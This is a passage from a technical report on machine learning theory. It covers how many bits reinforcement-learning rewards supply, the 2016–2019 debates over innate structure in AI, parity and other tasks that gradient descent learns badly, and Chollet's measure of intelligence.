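In another evaluation that the paper cites, the same model already scored 88% on the same kind of problem before this training, so much of the 15-point gain may come from details such as the format of answers. The result on harder problems is more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every weight raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have been pretrained on similar problems, which would make the required change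 even smaller.

Denser signals can still help if they come from a good source. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher model with rewards, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. On mathematics, students earned 10% higher rewards than models that learned from rewards directly for the same number of steps. Across four subjects, students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy, with updates that were on average 14,796 times more compressible. So token-level information is not always noise, although the teacher had to learn from rewards first.

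Needing few bits can even be an advantage, for the same reason that short rules are unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how far accuracy can drop between training problems and new ones. If an update takes C bits to state, there are m training problems and researchers sample many answers to each, the drop is at most about

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

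with confidence 1 − δ. With 10,000 problems and 95% confidence, this is about 6 percentage points for an update of 100 bits. For an update of 10,000 bits it is 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

### What a model retains from its rewards

Tan and colleagues measured how much information models store about particular training examples. They trained the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems, using either the correct answers or rewards, and both versions reached about 94% accuracy. They compared how well each model compressed the answers it had trained on and answers it had not seen. After correcting for differences in difficulty, they found that the model trained on correct answers had stored about 193 bits specific to its examples, and the model trained on rewards about 57. These figures exclude what the models learned about addition in general, which nobody has yet measured in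 bits.

The experiment also included secrets that a model could learn only from the training targets, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in these codes, and reinforcement learning stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model trained with reinforcement learning made 1,536 guesses, and at most 10 were right. It never guessed an eight-digit secret correctly, so it never received a reward for one.

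The one-bit limit does not stop a model from memorising answers it already tends to give. In the addition task, the untrained model was right 77% of the time. A reward for a correct sum makes the whole answer more likely, and raising an answer's probability from one half to one takes only one bit.

Counting the available bits puts an upper limit on what a model can learn. This can rule out some tasks, but it can't by itself establish whether learning will succeed. An eight-digit secret contains about 26 bits, and a model that guesses at random will be right about once in 90 million attempts, so pass-or-fail rewards can't realistically teach it. The number of bits a task needs also depends on what the model already knows. If a model checks its work in one answer out of eight, training it to do so every time takes about three bits. A network with random weights would first have to learn to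 read and write, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees with Patel that rewards are far too sparse for that.

Hinton's count treated every weight as unknown at the start, which made the requirement as large as possible. Reasoning models are at the other extreme, because pretraining has already supplied most of what they need. Ord suspects that the shortage of bits will make progress narrow, with models improving on the tasks that developers choose for training and much less on others. DeepMind's early game-playing systems were narrow in this way. One was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child. The one-bit limit is compatible with Ord's prediction but does not imply it, since a three-bit change such as checking one's work could help with many tasks.

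## The dispute over innate structure, 2016–2019

How much a learner must get from data depends on what it starts with. Children start with a good deal, or acquire it within months. Between 2016 and 2019, cognitive scientists and AI researchers argued about whether machines need a similar start.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) made the case from psychology. By two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. From about three months, they begin to distinguish characters who hinder others from neutral ones. Lake and colleagues call these abilities intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and regard both as causal models, which represent how events come about and not just which features occur together.

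Suppose one figure heads for a box and a second blocks its way. A learner that associates blocking with bad behaviour needs an exception if the box contains something harmful, another if the first figure knows this and wants the box anyway, and another if the first figure is a villain. A learner that represents goals and beliefs can handle all these cases with the same few concepts, so its model has the shorter description once there are a few such cases.

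The paper's main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) used reinforcement learning to learn such games from the pixels and the score. After about 924 hours of Frostbite, it reached less than 10% of the level of a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but the version that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours. In an informal test, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's score after at most 20 minutes of practice.

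Adults come to Frostbite after years of dealing with objects, goals and other games, while the DQN began with nothing. Lake and colleagues treat this difference as the point of the comparison rather than an objection to it, and they take no position on whether the useful knowledge is innate or learned. Frostbite is therefore good evidence that a rich starting point reduces the data needed, but not that programmers have to write that starting point by hand. Lake and colleagues make a stronger claim about gradient descent, suggesting that adjusting the weights of a fixed architecture may never build such knowledge from scratch, however much data there is, because evolution could also vary the architecture.

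### Marcus against LeCun

In October 2017, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun debated at New York University whether AI needs more innate structure. The announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, contrasts innate machinery for particular domains with general mechanisms for learning from the environment, which LeCun favoured.

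*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) lists the ten candidates for innate structure that Marcus proposed at the debate. They include representations of objects, operations over variables, a distinction between a kind of thing and an individual example of it, causality, and the ability to weigh costs and benefits. By Marcus's account, LeCun answered that none needed to be innate.

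This answer was surprising because the list also included translation invariance, the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears, which LeCun's own convolutional networks build in. LeCun discussed such structure with the linguist Christopher Manning at Stanford in February 2018. According to See (2018), who moderated, LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" because any built-in assumption will be wrong for some of the data. He claimed that a similar network without the constraints would work just as well but take longer to train, and guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years. Manning called structure a "necessary good" that lets systems learn more from less data. Both accepted that structure makes learning more efficient, but they disagreed about whether it would remain worthwhile as learning methods improved.

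Marcus cited Wolpert's theorem and the bias-variance argument of Geman and colleagues, but neither shows that a learner needs anything as specific as his ten items. His biological evidence is more relevant. Some people answer that evolution is a form of learning, so a network's long training corresponds to evolution as well as childhood. Marcus replies that evolution produces built-in knowledge and is not an alternative to it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed a related argument from the genome in 2019. For an engineer, though, evolution shows only that a long search can find a good starting point.

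### What AlphaZero had built in

Two months after the debate, DeepMind produced a test case that both sides could cite as support. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to try out continuations, running 800 simulations per move during training, and then chooses a move. Training moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and its estimates towards the game's actual result, so that the network guides later searches better.

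AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, over 44 million games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been very good at choosing which moves to consider.

DeepMind's programmers supplied:

- the rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move and to recognise and score the end of a game
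- the tree search itself
- a convolutional network, with inputs and outputs arranged to match the grid of the board
- a few settings, such as a maximum game length and an amount of random exploration based on the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero learned the rest from self-play, including how to judge a position and which moves to consider. It also rediscovered the twelve most common human chess openings.

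Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of the domain except the rules. Marcus replied that it was a hybrid of deep learning and classical symbolic methods, much like the systems he had been advocating. The two descriptions are compatible because DeepMind was counting knowledge about particular games, while Marcus was counting everything the program did not learn. In this report's terms, AlphaZero supplements deep learning with search.

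A better test is to remove a built-in component and see what happens. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, and the previous program, AlphaGo Zero, used this fact to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, as *Learning to Play* (2026) also notes, yet it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Other details had changed too, so this was not a controlled experiment. In another test, the team replaced the grid of possible moves in chess and shogi with a plain list. The final results were almost identical but training was slightly slower, as LeCun's view would predict.

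In 2019, DeepMind removed the rules from the search as well. Its program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves and matched AlphaZero at all three games. But it still used tree search, which Marcus had considered the most important built-in component.

AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. Marcus pointed out that none of these copies could switch to a board of a different size without being retrained, whereas a person can.

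### Marcus's ten objections

In January 2018, Marcus set out a broader case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. The paper lists ten objections to deep learning but proposes keeping it as "one tool among many" and combining it with symbolic systems.

Marcus traced many of the objections to a single problem, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied other even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, such as by turning 15 into 14.

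The network failed to copy odd numbers because it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The last input was always 0 during training, so gradient descent never changed the weights attached to it. The correct last output was also always 0, so the network learned to produce 0 there. "Copy the number" and "copy it, but end with 0" fit the examples equally well. People prefer the first rule, but these networks were biased towards the second. A network that used the same weights for every digit would have copied odd numbers too, but its designer would have had to choose that structure.

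The table compares the ten objections with the position at the end of 2026.

| Objection | Marcus's example or reason | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People can learn "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from a definition | Wrong about definitions, which models can use at once; still true of training |
| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | A system that had mastered the game Breakout failed when the paddle moved up or down | Transfer is much broader, but unfamiliar data still cause errors |
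| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Clauses inside other clauses | No longer true of ordinary sentences |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | No longer true of everyday text |
| Is not transparent | Millions of weights without readable labels | Still largely true |
| Integrates poorly with prior knowledge | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Wrong about common sense, which models acquire from text; adding a chosen rule to the weights is still hard |
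| Cannot inherently separate cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Models explain such cases correctly; how far this extends to new ones is disputed |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends, a forecasting system that missed a peak in flu cases | Still true of stored knowledge, though models can look up new information |
| Is easy to fool | An image classifier took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Still true, although the successful attacks have changed |
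| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantee of good performance on new kinds of data | Still true |

Most of these described deep learning as it was in 2018, and Marcus worded them carefully, with "thus far" in nearly every heading. But he also made predictions, suggesting that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and it has improved enormously since. He wrote that common-sense reasoning lay essentially outside its scope and called for "entirely different sorts of tools" alongside it. Language models now answer his example questions easily. Those questions have been online for years, so correct answers to them prove little, but the models also answer newly invented ones.

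Marcus's most informative mistake was about self-supervised learning. He considered systems that predict the next frame of a video and saw no progress towards open-ended inference, interpretability or ease of debugging. Language models apply the same idea by predicting the next word, and they routinely draw open-ended inferences. He was right that prediction would not make networks easy to interpret or debug.

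The problem of generalising beyond the training data remains. In slides from March, Rogers (2026) still asks why models consistently perform worse on data that differ from their training data. Developers have made the problem much less noticeable by training on so much text that few everyday questions fall far outside it. A language model can copy an odd number, but this does not show that it would have passed Marcus's original test, because its training data included many odd numbers.

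Marcus also proposed four harder challenges: answering open-ended questions about any video or text, reasoning scientifically, learning games in a way that helps with other games, and having a robot build things such as tents or shelves from instructions. Progress has been much faster on text and science than on the robot.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Marcus wanted AI researchers to study what children start with and build in something similar. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of the field that this kind of project fails. The essay gives four main cases:

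- In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with learning from self-play also important.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
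- In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that searched for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers design systems as if the amount available were fixed. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. The added knowledge also complicates a system and makes it harder for the system to benefit from more computation. Eventually a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes that system. Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only general methods of discovery, not ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. Lake and colleagues, like Marcus, wanted machines to start with similar ideas.

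The cases are good evidence that researchers have overestimated the long-term value of their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that building in almost none is best. Silver and colleagues describe the 1997 chess program as similar to later ones that evaluated positions with features handcrafted by grandmasters, so it combined search with a great deal of human knowledge. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and some invariances. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in March 2019 that machine learning moves human design work elsewhere, for example into the choice of network structure, rather than eliminating it.

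Sutton's essay isn't specifically an argument for deep learning, because he names both search and learning as methods that can use unlimited computation, and the learning could take some other form. This makes AlphaZero's tree search hard to assign to one side of the dispute. Marcus and Sutton could agree on the facts about AlphaZero but disagree about what they implied, because Marcus saw the search as innate symbolic machinery and Sutton saw it as the kind of general method that researchers *should* build in.

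### Welling's reply

The machine learning researcher Max Welling objected that cheaper computation does not always bring more data in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?*, which appeared within weeks of Sutton's essay. He argued that data are limited in many domains, and that a model of how they arise can make up for some of what is missing. For example, an astronomer who knows the law of gravity can work out a planet's orbit from three good sightings. A network without that law would first need data from many orbits, which a faster computer would not provide.

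Games are unusual because a program that has the rules can generate as much data as its computers have time to play. AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess required electricity and hardware, but nobody had to collect them. A hospital studying a rare disease cannot generate its data this way. Clark (2019), in a newsletter discussing Welling's essay, saw a tension between research that relies on computation and research that relies on data, and worried that the two groups would end up speaking different languages.

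Physics provides some support for Welling. In his notes, the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where people's knowledge of a domain is weak. This is a sensible limit on Sutton's argument, because the symmetries of a physical theory are exact and known in advance, unlike a grandmaster's opinion of a chess position. Building them in is therefore much less likely to hold a system back later.

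Language models complicate the argument further because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. In September 2025, Sutton called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, since they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted by Rogers). By then, according to *The Bitter Return*, he had concluded that they are a dead end. He favours systems that learn from their own experience.

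Marcus now says that Sutton, LeCun and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, share his criticism of relying on language models alone. But Marcus and Sutton object for nearly opposite reasons. Marcus thinks these models have too little built-in structure, whereas Sutton thinks they depend too heavily on what people already know.

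## Tasks that examples alone teach badly, from 2017

Marcus based his objections on what deep learning had failed to do so far. Learning theory provides a more exact objection. A few dozen examples can fully determine a simple rule that gradient descent still can't find in any realistic amount of time.

Suppose 50 switches control a lamp, which lights when the number of "on" switches in some hidden subset is odd. Such a rule is called a *parity*. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, so identifying the hidden one takes 50 bits, and each observation of the lamp supplies at most one bit.

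Linear algebra gets close to this minimum. Let sᵢ be 1 if switch i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and do arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each observation becomes an equation. With three switches, for example, suppose the lamp is lit when only 1 and 2 are on, dark when only 2 and 3 are on, and lit when only 3 is on. The equations are s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 0 and s₃ = 1. Solving them gives s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, so the subset is switches 2 and 3. With 50 switches, 60 random observations determine the subset about 99.9% of the time, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly.

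### Why averages hide the subset

Gradient descent follows changes in the average loss, which helps only if a partly correct rule does better than a wrong one. With parities, it doesn't. A guess that includes every switch in the hidden subset except one is right when that switch is off and wrong when it is on, so it is right half the time, the same as random guessing. This is true of every wrong subset, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all settings.

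In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced the *statistical query* model to study learners of this kind. The learner can query the average of any quantity that depends on an example and its label, but it has no access to individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a fixed tolerance. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains that an approximate gradient is an average of this kind.

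Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the quantity lies between −1 and 1. Parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of the quantity's correlations with all 2⁵⁰ of them add up to at most 1. At most a million parities can therefore have a correlation with it above 0.001. For all the others, the learner can get the same answer as if the labels were random. Each query thus eliminates at most a million of the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets, and the learner may need a billion queries. Each query needs about a million examples to reach this accuracy, so the total is about 10¹⁵, or 2⁵⁰, evaluations of an example. Changing the tolerance changes the number of queries but not this total. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that such learners can't do much better than trying every subset.

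*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) tested this on networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any parity exactly. Learning became harder as the number of inputs grew, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. By the calculation above, 30 inputs would take about a billion (2³⁰) evaluations.

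They also proved a limit on the part of the gradient that depends on the subset. Its squared size, averaged over all subsets, is at most G²/2ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The bound applies to every architecture, so adding layers or units is not a general solution.

Training can fail without getting caught in a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped network that can represent parity and has essentially no misleading minima. Training can still stall at a half-learned solution, because every path down from it starts out almost flat.

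More data doesn't solve the problem either. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version of the limit for finite training sets, and its guarantee of failure gets stronger as the set grows. Different parities correlate by chance in a small sample, which makes the proof harder, but these correlations average out as the sample grows.

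*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) addresses two weaknesses in Kearns's result. Kearns's result allows an adversary to choose the errors in the answers, and it shows only that every algorithm fails on *some* parity. In practice, networks also struggle with the parity of all the inputs, where there is no hidden subset to find. Shoshani and Shamir proved that a standard network with one hidden layer fails on any fixed parity of enough inputs, even when the errors are ordinary random noise. With standard starting weights and a million training steps, however, their proof applies only to parities of well over a thousand inputs, while networks in experiments fail at about 30.

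### When gradient descent escapes the limit

Small subsets are much easier to find. If only three of the 50 switches matter, there are 19,600 possible subsets, and ordinary networks can find the right one. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that common networks need a number of training steps that grows like dᵏ⁻¹ when k of d inputs matter. With 50 switches, each extra switch in the subset would multiply the number of steps by about 50. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that a wider network can make up for having fewer examples, and that more examples can make up for a narrower network.

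Gradient descent can also exceed the limits of statistical query learning if its averages are precise enough to reveal individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) works out how precise they must be. Let b be the number of examples in each batch and ρ the rounding error in the gradient. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, including those that use linear algebra. If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², it can do no more than a statistical query learner. With a rounding error of 0.001, gradient descent can exceed the limits with batches of fewer than 125 examples, but not with batches of many millions. Whether it can do so with batches between these sizes is unknown.

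This workaround is mostly theoretical. The proof uses a network whose architecture and starting weights make it work like a general-purpose computer, and Shoshani and Shamir call such designs "sufficiently contrived". In effect, the designer builds the linear algebra into the network before training begins. Ordinary networks trained with small batches don't learn it.

Linear algebra fails when some labels are wrong, because a few wrong equations ruin the solution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, each still carries about 0.53 bits, so around 150 examples should be enough to identify one of 2⁵⁰ subsets, but nobody knows a fast way to do it. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power d/log d. Parity is therefore an argument for replacing gradient descent, at least on that task, only when the labels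 are free of noise, since the noisy version is hard for every known method.

### What intermediate steps change

In a second experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the number of downward slopes. The network learned the task from these labels alone when k was one or two, but failed completely when k was three, even after 20,000 training steps. Another network, which also received the slope of each line as a label, reached a good solution within 2,500 steps.

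The extra labels help because each one depends on only a few values. Suppose the hidden subset contains 32 of 64 inputs, and the training data include the parity of the first two inputs in the subset, then of the next two, and so on. There are only 2,016 possible pairs of inputs. The correct pair predicts its label every time, while every other pair is right about half the time, so a modest number of examples is enough to identify the correct one. The learner can then combine these results in pairs until it reaches the final answer.

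*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that intermediate labels can let a neural network learn an otherwise unlearnable task. With enough of these labels, a simple recurrent network can learn any function computable in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from final answers alone, so adding intermediate labels to the training data would help where replacing deep learning would not.

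Kim and Suzuki extended the result to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer calculates each output using attention, which takes weighted averages of the tokens before it. Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update if training provides the correct earlier steps and somewhat more than d² examples.

They then trained models on 100,000 examples, each with 64 inputs, 32 of which mattered. The model that saw only final answers made no progress, while the one that saw correct earlier steps solved the task. A third model also had labels for the steps but had to build on its own earlier answers, and its errors accumulated until training became unstable. Adding a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable fixed this.

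Kim and Suzuki made the transformer's task much easier by fixing the part that computes the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which two bits to combine at each step. The result is evidence that step-by-step labels work with a suitable architecture, not that they work alone.

Rewards can teach the steps too. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, proved that a similar transformer learns parity in one update if it receives a reward for each correct step. It learns almost nothing about the subset if it is rewarded only for the final answer. Each of those final-answer rewards still carries a full bit, because a model that guesses parities is right half the time. About 60 of them would identify a subset of 50 switches by linear algebra, but the usual update loses that information by averaging.

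Step-by-step labels save far more computation than data. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) studied how many examples a learner with unlimited computing power needs to learn a rule that is applied T times to reach an answer. If the examples show every step, the number needed doesn't depend on T. If they show only final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the kind of rule. Since the number of examples grows at most in proportion to T, the exponential gap for parity comes from the computation needed to find the rule.

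Such steps could be classed as either data or inductive bias. Formally they are data, because they are part of the training set and carry information about the rule. But in the parity experiments, only someone who already knew the hidden subset could have written them. Like rotated photographs that teach a network to ignore orientation, they put a designer's knowledge into the examples instead of the architecture.

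Language models learn the steps from worked solutions that people wrote for other reasons, on almost every subject. Because nobody had to design these solutions for a particular task, this is much closer to learning from data than to building in structure. But if nobody has solved a problem, there are no worked solutions to learn from.

Training on easier problems first can sometimes replace labelled intermediate steps. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model learned to compute the parity of the first few bits, then of one more bit at a time, and created its own internal tokens to store intermediate results. It did much better than a model that saw the same sequence of problems but had no such tokens. The tokens needed no labels, but a person still had to choose the order of the problems.

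### How much a matching architecture saves

In a fully connected network, every input feeds into every unit of the next layer. A wide enough one can compute anything a convolutional network can. But Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved, in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, that convolutional networks can learn from far fewer examples.

Their simplest example uses lists of d numbers that are all zero except for a single 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Suppose a fully connected network is trained on d/2 examples, so at least half the positions are new to it. With the usual random starting weights and plain gradient descent, rotating all the training and test inputs together would not change its predictions. Its prediction for a test input can therefore depend only on how that input lines up with the training inputs. In a new position,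 a 1 and a −1 are both at right angles to every training input, so the network does no better than chance there and is wrong on at least a quarter of all cases. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so what it learns at one carries over to the rest.

The main theorem uses a different task, which is to decide whether, in a list of d numbers, the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows like d², while a suitable convolutional network needs only a fixed number, whatever the size of d. A learner that treats all rotations alike must use the labels to find out which rotated version of the task it has been given, and specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes about d²/2 numbers. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d² is over nine million.

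The fully connected network also has a bias, which is to treat all rotations of the input alike. This suits images badly because a mixture of distant pixels is rarely as meaningful as a single pixel and its neighbours. Adam, a widely used optimizer, adjusts its step size for each weight separately, so it doesn't treat all rotations alike. For fully connected networks trained with Adam, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap, with the number of examples needed growing like d, on a task that resembles recognising textures.

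Convolution can also reduce computation. In one task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to find the corners in a line graph of 100 points. A filter with three weights can do this, but a fully connected layer has to learn 10,000. Because the filter had only three weights, rescaling its inputs took little computation, and the number of training steps then no longer depended on the length of the graph.

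Building in a symmetry similarly reduces the number of examples needed. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the reduction for kernel regression, a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. If the right answer stays the same under a finite group of transformations, building this symmetry into the method has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the size of the group. The factor is eight for the symmetries of a Go board, and 10!, or about 3.6 million, when the order of ten objects doesn't matter.

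For continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, the gain can be larger, because they reduce the number of dimensions the learner has to cover. The error falls with the number of examples n like

n^(−s/(s + d/2))

where d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth the target is. Take s = 4 and d = 6. Cutting the error a hundredfold then takes about 3,200 times as many examples. If rotational symmetry removes three of the dimensions, it takes about 560 times as many.

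These gains require a symmetry that holds, and they can be smaller in practice. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the gain approaches the full size of the group only as the number of examples grows, so with few examples it may be much less than 3.6 million. Both results are about kernel methods, and trained equivariant networks may behave differently.

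Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, connect architecture to the earlier idea of a prior. If a network with random weights has probability p of being close to the target, the number of examples it needs is at least roughly proportional to log(1/p). A good architecture raises p, so the network needs fewer bits from the data. But as with parity, gradient descent may not find the rule even when the data contain enough bits.

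### Longer inputs and longer chains

*Length generalization* means succeeding on inputs longer than any in the training data. Suppose a network trains on lists of up to 20 bits, each labeled with its parity, and is then tested on lists of 40. The rule "use only the first 20 bits" fits the training data just as well as the intended rule, so the data doesn't determine which to learn, just as Marcus's even numbers didn't determine what to do with odd ones. A recurrent network reads one bit at a time and uses the same weights at each step. It can learn to flip a stored bit whenever it reads a 1, which works at any length.

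A transformer is less suited to this task because its attention layers compute averages. Changing one bit in a long list reverses the answer but barely changes an average over the list. Each layer computes several averages in parallel, each in a separate "head", and *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. No amount of training would therefore make a single-layer model with 16 heads perfect on lists of 17 bits.

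Other transformers can represent parity at greater lengths, but *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes that some known designs rely on features that standard gradient methods can't train. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which the loss oscillated strongly near the right weights, making them hard to reach. Writing out intermediate steps makes each prediction simpler, because a model needs only its last result and the next bit to continue a running parity, however long the list is. But it must still find the right bit at positions it never saw in training.

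The problem extends beyond parity. Rocha and colleagues cite a study by Delétang and colleagues, who trained 20,910 models and found that a model's architecture predicted how well it generalised. In some cases, large amounts of extra data and training time produced no useful generalisation, even though the networks had enough capacity.

Errors also accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 90% of the time. Wies and colleagues proved more generally that the final answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured when all earlier steps are correct. Long chains can therefore work if each step is reliable enough.

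Rocha and colleagues cite reports that language models' performance collapses as they combine more steps, and argue that small errors inevitably compound in any system that uses fitted approximations. The reports describe older models, and current ones complete much longer chains of steps. Current models can also check and correct their work, which the argument doesn't account for. Compounding errors are a real problem, but the evidence doesn't establish a fixed limit on how many steps a model can complete.

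One way to avoid the problem is to have the network write a program. Rocha and colleagues argue that a fitted component's limitations affect an answer only if that component is used to calculate it. A network may make mistakes while writing a parity program, but a correct program works on lists of any length that fits in memory. This approach adds exact computation to deep learning, and the network still has to learn to write the program.

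### Matching the remedy to the failure

All these tasks are hard for some networks to learn from examples, but for different reasons, so they call for different remedies.

| Task | Do the data determine the rule? | Obstacle | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of lists longer than any in training | No | Rules that agree on short lists differ on long ones | Longer examples, or a bias towards repeating the same step |
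| Hidden parity of 50 switches | Yes, with about 60 examples | Averages contain almost no trace of the subset | Linear algebra, or labels for intermediate steps |
| The same parity with 10% of labels wrong | Yes, with about 150 examples | No known fast method for large numbers of switches | Labels for intermediate steps |
| Comparing sums of squares with a fully connected network | Yes | The number of examples grows like d² | Convolution, or much more data |

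The first three rows give little support to the idea that more examples of the same kind will eventually be enough. They also give little support to building in knowledge of objects or causes, because what was missing was a repeated step, an algorithm or a worked solution. In the last row, data and structure can substitute for each other, so the choice depends on which takes fewer resources.

In most everyday tasks, unlike parity, a partly correct rule does better than a wrong one, which gives gradient descent a signal to follow. Encryption is an important exception, because its designers deliberately prevent this. For any other task, failure on parity is a reason to check whether partly correct rules do better than wrong ones, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

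## Abstract puzzles as a test of learning from few examples, from 2019

People often work out an unfamiliar rule from two or three examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, proposed a way to test machines for this ability. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and its experience.

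### Intelligence as a ratio of bits

The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it receives X as input, so it counts the bits of S that X does not supply. Chollet measures three things as fractions of H(S):

- *Priors* are the part of the solution that the learner has before training. If A is the learner's initial state, P = (H(S) − H(S | A)) / H(S).
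- *Experience* is the relevant information that training offers and the learner doesn't already have. If Aₜ is the learner's state at step t and dₜ is the data it receives then, E = Σ (H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dₜ)) / H(S).
- *Generalization difficulty* is the part of the solution that is missing from both the initial learner and the simplest program that does best on the training examples. If B is that program, GD = H(S | A, B) / H(S).

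The learner's efficiency on a task is GD / (P + E), where GD is the generalization difficulty, P is the learner's prior knowledge and E is its experience. Chollet multiplies this by the skill required and the value of having it. He then averages the result over possible courses of training, counting those that don't produce the required skill as zero, and over a chosen range of tasks.

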